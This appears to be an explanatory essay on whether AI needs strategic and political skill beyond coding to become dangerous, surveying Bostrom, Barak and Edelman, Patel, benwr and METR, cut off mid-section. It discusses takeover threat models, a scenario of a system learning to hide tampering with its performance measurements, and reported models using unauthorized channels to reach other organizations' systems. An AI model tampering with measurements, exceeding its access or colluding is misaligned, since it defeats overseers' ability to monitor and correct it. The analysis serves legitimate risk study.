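# Whether AI needs skills beyond coding, such as strategy and politics, before it becomes dangerous

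## The question and the skills it turns on

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about which skills would make an AI system seriously dangerous. The disagreement has become more pressing because AI systems now write software very well but do noticeably worse at work that calls for judgment. Some writers find this reassuring. They argue that even an AI system that programs better than any engineer could not seize or keep power, because that takes planning against opponents and the support of other people. Others reply that technical skill does enough harm by itself, that it can produce the missing skills, or that people can supply them.

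Strategic skill here means the ability to form and carry out long plans while other agents respond to them. Political skill means the ability to win trust, allies and authority from people and institutions. The term *superhuman coder* comes from the AI 2027 scenario and means a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but faster and more cheaply.

The claim that a superhuman coder would not be dangerous enough to worry about conflates three questions. The first is which skills an AI would need to take over without anyone's help. In a takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse. The second is which skills an AI would need for people to do harm with it. The user brings the motive and the plan, and perhaps money and a laboratory, so the AI may only have to provide one technical piece that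 the user lacks. The third is which skills an AI needs in order to acquire the rest. A system that negotiates badly but is very good at improving AI might build a successor that negotiates well.

A person can consistently say that a program without political skill could never take over unaided, that it could still help a small group cause a disaster, and that it might not lack political skill for long. Much of the argument is about whether a given skill is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. A skill is necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it brings about the outcome on its own. For example, a petrol car needs fuel to drive under its own power, but fuel is not sufficient, because the car won't start with a flat battery. If the owner only wants to get the car to a garage, fuel isn't even necessary, because a tow truck can take it there. Similarly, an AI might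 need political skill to take power alone, but not if it had powerful human helpers.

### Four answers

The first possible answer is that AI needs a broad range of skills before it becomes dangerous. On this view, humans can disconnect a system, legislate against it, or arrest the people running it, and only a system with strategic and political skill could anticipate and survive those moves. The weak point is the assumption that humans would have time to respond.

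Someone who thinks technical skill is enough will argue that a cyberattack or a new weapon might do its damage before any contest of strategy begins. This is more plausible for great harm than for takeover, because a system that takes over must stay in control after people understand what happened.

Other writers accept that breadth matters but expect technical skill to lead to it. One route is bootstrapping, in which an AI uses one skill, above all skill at improving AI, to acquire the others. Another is transfer, in which training on some tasks improves a system at tasks it never trained on. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a stark version of the bootstrapping view in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If AI systems enter a feedback loop of improving AI, she expects the resulting systems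 to develop new weapons quickly and to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Because this path to power relies on weapons, it requires technical skill at the end as well as at the start. The evidence for the loop is hard to assess. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests, mostly because of AI. However, Anthropic redacted the most important data, and Cotra herself has called for far more concrete evidence.

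The remaining answer is that people supply whatever the AI lacks. They might do so maliciously, as users with a plan, or innocently, as managers and officials who hand decisions to a system because it seems competent. A person can hold several of these views at once, such as one about takeover and another about misuse.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential breakdown of the relevant skills in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He observed that AI systems might be good at very different things, and he identified six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table follows *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter.

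| Superpower | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Bootstrapping the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging the courses of action it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
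| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover |

Coding is not on the list, but it contributes most directly to hacking and intelligence amplification, and a good programmer can also earn money. Strategizing is close to strategic skill as the term is used here, and social manipulation overlaps with political skill, though honest politicians have political skill too. The list includes escape from human control under both hacking and social manipulation, so a technical method could replace a social one for at least one task that a takeover might require.

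Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A superhuman coder has to beat only one company's best engineer, so it could fall far short of that standard. Thousands of copies working together might come closer, but they would have to substantially outperform all the world's other programmers and the AI systems those programmers use.

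Bostrom pointed out, however, that an AI with some of the six skills could use them to develop others. Strong skill at AI research, for example, might let it build its own social skills. In his takeover story, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps develops whichever superpowers it lacked. After this, it makes a robust long-term plan, behaves agreeably while it prepares and, if it needs to, escapes human control. Finally, it seizes power openly. The AI in this story doesn't need strategic or political skill at the outset, but it does need them, or something that replaces them, before it starts preparing, and humans might notice and intervene before then.

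Bostrom also argued that a few narrow strengths could in principle be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is patient, careful about existential risks and internally coordinated, and it has no opponents. The reason for thinking that an AI needs strategy and politics is that it would have opponents, so Bostrom's argument cannot settle whether it could do without those skills.

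The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to an earlier step in the argument, from intelligence to power. Bostrom had started from the observation that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The objection weakens any quick inference that a more intelligent machine would rule over humans. It has much less force against concerns about misuse, because the humans involved may already have power.

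### Later lists of dangerous skills

More recent work distinguishes technical from political skills but treats both as dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. "Dangerous capabilities" and competition between developers or states tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance that, under business as usual, dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

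That category includes political strategy as well as cyber-offence, AI development, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons development, awareness of the system's own situation, and the ability to spread copies of itself. Saeri and colleagues keep a separate category for people who deliberately use AI to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, though they accept that the two overlap in practice. An AI that helps someone synthesize a bioweapon, for example, plausibly belongs in both. The high rating doesn't show that political strategy is necessary for catastrophe, or that cyber-offence is sufficient, because the experts rated all these capabilities together, and the harm could come from malicious users, systems with the wrong goals or system failure.

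A more explicit separation comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways in which AI could contribute to extinction, civilizational collapse or permanent loss of human control. They point out that a system may excel at software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it. To describe how an AI could act on its own in the world, they distinguish its capability (C), its autonomy (A), its access to outside channels of influence (X), its persistence over time (P) and its strategic competence (S). Strategic competence here covers anticipating how others will respond, allocating resources and changing plans when the first actions fail. They then write the system's potential for independent, consequential action as

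Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

and deliberately leave the function g unspecified.

Much of the dispute about breadth is about how g combines its five terms. If g multiplied them, a system with zero strategic competence would have zero potential, however well it coded, and breadth would be necessary. If g added them, enough technical capability could make up for poor strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal multiplication because it would hide differences between mechanisms. A pathway that depends on sustained influence, or on getting around people who try to intervene, requires strategic competence, and anyone proposing one has to explain where the AI gets it. Other failures don't require it, since an error can have large consequences without any plan against human opposition, and a narrow capability can matter a great deal if it operates through a powerful interface.

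They also describe how AI could gain authority without political skill, defined above as the ability to win authority. People sometimes give authority away, and institutions could delegate one decision after another to systems that appear more capable or efficient than people. Each step could be reasonable on its own, yet humans could end up with no practical way to reverse the arrangement. This is only a possible path, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation by itself does not amount to disempowerment.

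### Narrow in subject and narrow in action

Writers who propose "narrow" AI as a safe alternative may mean a system that is narrow in subject, which is competent in only one field, such as chess or protein structure. They may instead mean a system that is narrow in action, whose designers limit what it may do, for instance to answering questions, however much it knows.

A chess program is usually narrow in both ways. An automated share trader knows one subject but acts directly on the world, since its orders move real money. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an extremely good trading AI could gather a large share of the world's wealth for its owners. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let that happen. The two disagree about whether the AI or its owners could keep the winnings once everyone else reacted, which takes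 strategic and political skill rather than skill at trading.

An oracle, a system designed only to answer questions, has the opposite profile, with broad knowledge but little ability to act. It might understand elections, military planning and human weakness better than any person does. The case for accepting oracles therefore depends entirely on the limits on what they can do, and evidence that AI lacks political knowledge would not support it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly contrast a system that answers and stops with one that chooses intermediate steps, acts, looks at the result and continues without approval. They add that even a text-only system has indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. Limits on action also depend on how people deploy a model, so someone can remove them by giving the same model tools and permissions, without teaching it anything new.

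### Where coding stands

The best-known measure of AI's technical skill is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

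Models then began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of analysis. Correcting a modelling mistake had just lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

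Data from inside companies suggest that agents are less capable on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. He has a good point about how tidy the test tasks are, and METR concedes much of it. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and that agents do worse on messier ones. Still,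 even the lower figures from inside companies show rapid improvement.

None of these numbers measures political skill. METR's earlier suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and aren't scored automatically. It describes AI capabilities as "jagged", far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work; three orders of magnitude is the difference between forty hours and 2.4 minutes.

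The November update included some tasks whose results are hard to check. Models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Political success takes time to become clear and is hard to score, so the same difficulty may well apply there. But these judgment tasks involve no rivals to outmanoeuvre or allies to win over, so a poor score on them is only indirect evidence of how a model would fare in politics.

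## An AI engineer against an AI chief executive: does strategy reward intelligence?

Even if training eventually makes AI systems good at judgment, they might not gain much of an advantage over people in strategy, because extra intelligence may be worth less there than in engineering. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery, and they assumed for the sake of argument that a system far better than all humans in many fields would one day exist. But they doubted that such a system would escape human control and prevail over people. They set misuse aside as a real but separate danger.

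### Two firms

Barak and Edelman think that humans facing an AI takeover will have AI too, so it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided humans, as stories about takeover often do. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. If the all-AI firm wouldn't crush the other, a power-seeking AI wouldn't easily crush people who had good AI tools.

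The comparison relies on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a design for a bridge or a program that meets a specification. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Picking shares to maximize next week's return is a short-term goal, and planning how to maximize a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. Barak and Edelman also consider how complex the plan is and how many people or systems it involves. A short-term AI is limited in how far ahead its goals reach, but it could still have broad knowledge and act in the world, for example by driving cars or trading shares.

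An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand that reason and check later whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be fully justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies and counter-replies. The board would have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. They also doubt that boards would trust an AI this much, given how much people argue about the merits of human chief executives.

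They conclude that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. Someone will build a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key areas, an AI without long-term goals will be far less powerful than one that has them.

Barak and Edelman accept the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. If the second is false, short-term systems are about as strong, and people can use them for defense, for example to write software that provably resists hacking or to monitor other AIs.

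This defence works only if people build it in time and the AI systems involved stay on their side. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay on the forum LessWrong described how the systems might not stay on people's side. A company may get better code by training a system on how its code performs in use than on people's reviews of it. The system might then learn to tamper with the measurements of that performance. If the company penalizes the tampering it notices, it could teach the system to tamper in ways that take longer to notice. Edelman thought that businesses would catch this, since a dishonest system, like a dishonest employee, would hurt their profits. That dispute is about what AI systems would come to want, while most of the essay is about whether skill in strategy would help them much if they did want power.

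Barak and Edelman considered which of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list would make an AI a leader. They thought that hacking, technology research and economic productivity were the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that limits on computing power might restrain intelligence amplification. On social manipulation, they argued that a large advantage in intelligence can be of little help, as when a person tries to get a dog to give up a bone. A reader replied that people are still much better at this than other dogs are, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The remaining superpower was strategizing, and their main reason for doubting that AI would dominate it comes from forecasting.

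### Forecasting the weather and forecasting politics

A supercomputer forecasts tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb does. Its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow. Eventually the best available forecast is just the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman say that the gap between a brilliant forecaster and a mediocre one closes over longer horizons, which is a stronger claim than that the distant future is hard to predict. They expect the same in business and politics, where plans run for years and depend on many people whose behavior is hard to predict.

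More precise measurements can bring sharply diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements then extends the forecast by two days at the same accuracy. Cutting that error a thousandfold, which is roughly ten halvings, extends it by only about twenty days. If politics works like this, even an enormous advantage in intelligence would extend foresight only modestly.

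This is a good argument against elaborate strategies that depend on a long chain of correct predictions. It is less useful for judging how close humans are to the point where more intelligence stops helping much. Barak and Edelman's chart shows that the useful range of weather forecasts has grown with better technology, and no unaided person could match a modern five-day forecast. The returns to intelligence in strategy could likewise diminish eventually and still be large just above the human level.

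Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the LessWrong discussion that not everything about the distant future is chaotic. Resources and technology accumulate, and economic growth has followed long trends, so a long-term planner can use these patterns. Barak replied that relatively simple rules capture the predictable part best, because complicated ones are more sensitive to noise.

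He may be right, but if simple strategies work best, an AI doesn't need a brilliant one. Anybody can come up with "acquire money, computers and allies". Doing it is the hard part, but many of the steps, such as breaking into a network or developing a product, are short-term tasks at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. Another reader argued similarly that an AI that couldn't out-plan people would choose a simple plan that relied on its engineering skill, such as hacking into as many computers as possible and installing its own code on them. Barak and Edelman can answer that the defenders will have excellent AI engineers too. The outcome then depends on whether the defenders put them to work early enough, and superior strategy may matter little.

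Strategy also differs from weather forecasting in that a strategist can change the plan. A firm that predicted each coming month slightly better than its rival, and adjusted accordingly, might be far ahead after ten years without ever making a good ten-year forecast. A later section describes direct tests of AI at forecasting and at running a business, which are better evidence than an analogy with the weather.

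### Doctors, chief executives and members of parliament

If long-term decisions reward intelligence only weakly, leaders might turn out to be less intelligent than professionals who solve more immediate problems. Barak and Edelman found this pattern in figures that Dal Bó and colleagues had published on Swedish men, using cognitive scores from the army's entrance examinations. The table gives the average score in each occupation in standard deviations above the mean. (About 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the mean.)

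| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Parliamentarians | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

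Chief executives of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors but scored lower on the test. Barak and Edelman reason that AI's main advantage will be processing large amounts of information quickly, and that tests like this one approximate that ability in humans. If leadership depended mainly on this ability, companies and countries would choose their leaders from roughly the top 0.1% of scorers. But about one man in five scores higher than the average chief executive of a large firm.

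The figures show that a high test score isn't enough to make someone a leader, but intelligence could still matter as much as any other trait. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on several unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charm, stamina and appetite for risk, and that chief executives are people whose combined score is three standard deviations above the mean. With n traits, their average on each one is 3/√n standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.5 with four traits and 0.87 with twelve, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms.

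In the same model, an average person who gained ten standard deviations of intelligence and nothing else would raise their combined score by 10/√12, or about 2.9, nearly enough to join the chief executives. But the model assumes that strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another, and a brilliant chief executive whom nobody trusts may achieve very little.

The table suggests that intelligence may help, because the average score of chief executives rises from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. One of Barak and Edelman's readers cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a study of the same Swedish data, which found that pay and company size increased steadily with cognitive ability, though the effect wasn't very large. These patterns might mean only that large firms prefer clever candidates.

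The scores also cover a small range. Nearly all humans are within a few standard deviations of the mean, so comparing doctors with mayors gives very weak evidence about a system as far beyond both as they are beyond a dog. Barak acknowledged that he couldn't rule out a leap in performance somewhere above the human range, but he saw no evidence for one. He reasoned that any computing system above a certain threshold can in principle compute whatever any other can, limited only by its total resources. But an AI might have far greater resources than a person, and in practice a chief executive needs answers in time to act on them.

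Leaders may need abilities that the army's test missed, such as reading people or earning their loyalty. Barak and Edelman don't dispute this, but they assume that AI's advantage will lie mainly in the ability the test measures. That assumption is questionable, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including speeches, negotiations and biographies of politicians, and there is no obvious reason they would learn only the skills the test measures.

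Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". In reply to a comment on the essay, he wrote that good evidence about the effect of intelligence on long-term planning was very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis. His fallback position was that even if smarter chief executives did better, a human with excellent short-term AI might get the same benefit.

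### Learning from rare successes

Barak and Edelman also doubted that anyone could easily train an AI in long-term strategy. In reinforcement learning, if the reward comes only at the end of a long task and each step carries some risk of a fatal mistake, almost every attempt fails and the system learns very little. If the chance of surviving each step is p, the chance of surviving H steps is p^H, which shrinks exponentially as H grows.

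A system that survives each step 99% of the time completes 100 steps in about 37% of attempts, and 1,000 steps in about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. A chess program can cope with these odds because it can play millions of games against itself and return to an earlier position to try a different move. A political candidate can't repeat the same election thousands of times, or go back and give a different speech.

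The calculation assumes that the reward arrives only at the end and that every mistake is fatal. Suppose instead that the 1,000-step task has a checkpoint every 100 steps and the system can return to the last checkpoint when it fails. It needs fewer than three attempts per stage on average, or about 27 short attempts in all. Software has many such checkpoints because a programmer can test each part before writing the next. Greater reliability also helps. With a 99.9% success rate per step, the system completes all 1,000 steps about 37% of the time without checkpoints. Politics offers some intermediate signals, such as polls and donations, but they can mislead, and a politician often can't undo a bad decision.

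A system can also learn about the long term from short tasks. Language models train on a very short task, predicting the next word, but they will do it better in a history of a war or a failed company if they know how wars and companies tend to go. One of Barak and Edelman's readers argued that language models therefore already understood quite a lot about longer-term events, and that a little extra training might be enough to make them pursue long-term goals. The same reader relayed the reply that humans are bad at long-term tasks too. A president can't practice the job for thousands of terms, so an AI wouldn't have to learn it very well to match one.

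Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, asked Barak whether he was forecasting that AIs in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods in varied environments, and suggested a bet. Barak's more modest forecast was that such an AI would work in steps, each making progress a human could understand. For example, a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by dividing the journey into short stages. Its makers wouldn't train it by repeatedly sending it on the whole journey and rewarding it only if it arrived.

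That forecast has held up reasonably well, but exponential decay has proved a weaker barrier than the essay suggested. AI systems now complete far longer tasks than they did in 2022, as METR's time horizons show. Most of those tasks are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, however many hours they take, because a computer or a person can judge the result when the work is done. Success at them shows that AI can carry out long plans, but not that it would plan better than a human opponent who had AI engineers.

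### Barak's later views

When Barak and Edelman posted the essay on LessWrong, they noted that it fitted Barak's views better than Edelman's. Barak now works at OpenAI as well as Harvard, and in his later writing he separates the engineer from the executive less sharply. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory, he predicted that there would be no clear interval between AI that can do expert AI research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. Later that year, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, he observed that the best coding models learn from very general data and are often good at many other tasks. He saw no reason why AI's impact would stay within software.

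By July 2026 Barak was more impressed by AI's planning. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, and Barak called it "clearly a model that can conceive and execute long-term plans". This does not quite reverse the 2022 essay, which had allowed that such a system was possible and denied only that AI would have much of an advantage in long-term work. A mathematical result is also a short-term product by the essay's definition, since mathematicians can judge it on its merits, and no opponent changes the problem halfway through.

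His reasons for expecting humans to stay in charge have changed more. In 2022 he relied on the idea that AI wouldn't be much better than people at strategy. He now puts more weight on how current models fail. Their failures usually relate to the task, and they don't secretly work together towards goals of their own, so people can use one model to monitor another. In March, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. Barak doesn't assume that it will last. He finds AI 2027, in which misaligned systems help build their successors, much more realistic than a sudden escape by a single AI. He considers that scenario less likely than he once might have, but doesn't think anyone can fully rule it out.

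There is already some reason to be cautious about collusion. OpenAI has since reported that several of its models communicated through unauthorized channels during a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to other organizations' systems. The models cooperated in ways that nobody had approved, though that isn't the same as an AI monitor covering up for the system it monitors.

Barak also says in the July post that AI should serve humanity and not lead it. This is a view about what people should allow, and there would be less need for it if AI were bound to be an unremarkable leader. But he hasn't withdrawn the 2022 essay, and a later post on Windows on Theory still refers readers to it.

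### Authority and trust

In the original discussion, Barak said he could imagine an AI ten times better than him at proving theorems. He was not at all sure that it would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president, because he didn't think information processing was the bottleneck in that job. In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a different bottleneck in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, where he argued that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate.

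Patel starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived, which suggests that the definition describes power. Defining intelligence more narrowly as abstract reasoning avoids this result, but then the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists, for example, don't run the world. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives him great authority.

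Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies are currently making AI systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks is only weakly tied to power. He adds that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this, because they reward a kind of strategic reasoning that matters less in real life. Like the Swedish scores, his evidence about physicists and presidents is limited to the human range.

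Patel sees a closer connection between intelligence and power in groups than in individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel also relies on the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national success. The national figures are weak evidence that IQ causes that success, because a rich country can pay for the schooling and health care that raise test scores. Patel thinks the likely future is automated firms outcompeting everyone else in normal capitalist ways, not a single AI outthinking everyone.

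This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if automated firms win, they may have little reason to keep their human chief executives. One of Barak and Edelman's readers asked how easily a human with an AI adviser could become an appendage of the AI. Barak answered that chief executives usually aren't the cleverest people in their companies, and that this doesn't make them appendages of their engineers. But a chief executive who has to approve thousands of AI decisions a day may have little real control. On the other hand, firms owe much of their power to courts, property law and customers. Like the share-trading AI discussed earlier, an automated firm could become extremely rich and still lose everything if a government turned against it.

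A reader who responded to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an AI could be a group by itself. Human projects give power to leaders because people have different abilities and somebody has to direct them. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could share the same goals, and with the right training data each might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. This is a good account of how the copies could cooperate, but it doesn't explain how they would get humans to obey them. For example, a million copies could draft a law but would still need a legislature to pass it. The argument is strongest for AIs that have their own robots, factories and power stations and no longer need human cooperation. It also assumes that training can produce political skill. Patel grants that it can, but training on code may not.

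Another of Patel's readers pointed out that the companies that make AI smarter also put it to work in business, the media, defence and government. Trevithick had no such company behind him. An AI that is good at coding could therefore gain influence because its makers sell it widely, even if it has no talent for politics.

AI might even have an advantage in winning trust, as a further reply to Patel suggested, because it can speak to every voter individually. A human candidate who spent fifteen minutes with each of 100 million voters would need 25 million hours, or about 2,850 years of nonstop conversation. A million copies of an AI could do it in just over a day, and none of them would have to be more persuasive than a good human canvasser. But voters might distrust the conversations or treat them as marketing calls, and rival candidates could use AI systems of their own. Current law would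 also require a human to hold the office, so the first person to gain power would be the politician whose campaign the AI was running.

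## Strategic skill as the threshold of danger, and whether people could supply it

Anyone who thinks coding isn't enough for a takeover should be able to say which skill would be. The LessWrong author benwr tried to do this in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, posted by mid-February 2025. He wanted to identify the point at which humanity would have lost to AI agents for good. He found the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and transformative AI, unhelpful because they leave open which capabilities matter. He suggested watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world.

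### The threshold

The human standard that benwr has in mind is a world-class chief executive, military officer or statesman. He thinks that strategic action currently takes at least the following skills:

- predicting the world accurately in some broad domain, and above all predicting how individuals and groups will behave;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
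- planning and acquiring resources over years, while adjusting the plan as circumstances change.

Persuasion and coalition building count as political skill here, so his threshold covers both abilities that a superhuman coder might lack.

benwr's main claim is that existential risks from AI agents, such as human extinction, will arrive no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after them. To build such agents safely, people would have to give them goals compatible with human interests or understand their capabilities accurately enough to enforce limits on them. If someone creates an agent without doing either, benwr would say that humanity lost on that day. There might be no immediate disaster, but people would have little say in what happened next, and once machines could do the physical work that humans do, people might no longer have the resources they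 need to survive.

An agent could reach this threshold without being good at everything. An agent that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube, benwr notes, could pay or persuade a person to solve one. By the same reasoning, it could hire electricians, lawyers and chemists. He is especially afraid of attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs obviously require strategic skill.

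benwr also considers an AI that becomes very good at improving AI without becoming a superhuman strategist. If the research cycle ran extremely fast, the systems would have no time to deal with live humans during training and would have to learn about people almost entirely from existing records. In principle this could prevent them from becoming superhuman strategists, though he doesn't find that plausible.

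The most contentious part of benwr's claim is "no sooner", which makes strategic skill necessary for existential risk from agents. (He leaves aside people who use AI to do harm.) An agent could prove him wrong by doing something irreversible through technical skill alone, and the post doesn't argue that this can't happen. He also concedes that his milestone is as vague as the ones he wants to replace, so it would be hard to tell when an agent had reached it.

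### A moving standard and an agent on a laptop

One LessWrong reader pointed out that the best human groups will use AI too. If the standard includes that help, it rises as AI improves, and agents might never meet it, however powerful they become. If the standard excludes it, an agent could meet the standard and still be weaker than the people around it, and it would then be odd to say that humanity had lost.

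benwr was happy for the standard to move, and he agreed that people could in principle keep it ahead of AI. This isn't his central hope, because he expects AI agents to have access to many of the same aids. A forecasting program that helps a human general would help an AI opponent too. His exceptions are changes to humans themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces. This is a good reason to doubt that people would keep a permanent lead. It is a weaker reason to expect them to lose, because an agent that only copies what works for people ends up level with them at best.

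Ozzie Gooen, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, made a simpler objection. He imagined building a small agent on his laptop that met neither of benwr's conditions for safety, and giving it very little money. The agent wouldn't achieve much, and humanity presumably wouldn't have lost. benwr answered that the agent wouldn't be strategically superhuman, because the term refers to acting in a particular situation, not just reasoning. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power, however clever it was. The laptop agent would be strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen still suspected that even those groups weren't very powerful without a lot of resources, but he agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and, say, $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

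benwr's answer rescues his claim at some cost. Take two copies of the same model, one on a disconnected laptop and the other in charge of a large company's accounts. They have identical skills, but only the copy with the accounts could be strategically superhuman in his sense. A laboratory test of the model therefore couldn't settle whether it had crossed the threshold. The claim that danger begins there also comes close to being true by definition, since an agent that can outdo the best human groups in the real world already has much of the power that people worry about. Patel made a similar complaint about defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals.

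A more informative question is how much an agent would gain from better strategy if its resources stayed the same. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, gives reasons to expect modest gains. Conventional wisdom is often decent. When leaders make bad decisions, the cause is often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness, and somebody has usually already recommended the right move. Many organizations do well because they have a monopoly or get a long list of details right. Gooen guesses that a 20% improvement in a company's overall strategy might increase its profits by only 0.5%. He offers no data for this figure, which is about ordinary business. The gain could be much larger in a war or a coup, where one decision can settle the outcome.

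### A good engineer and a bad strategist

Even if strategy matters a great deal, AI may be slow to learn it. Knight Lee argued in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (December 2024) that the first AGI might be very good at engineering but still worse than humans at strategy and wisdom.

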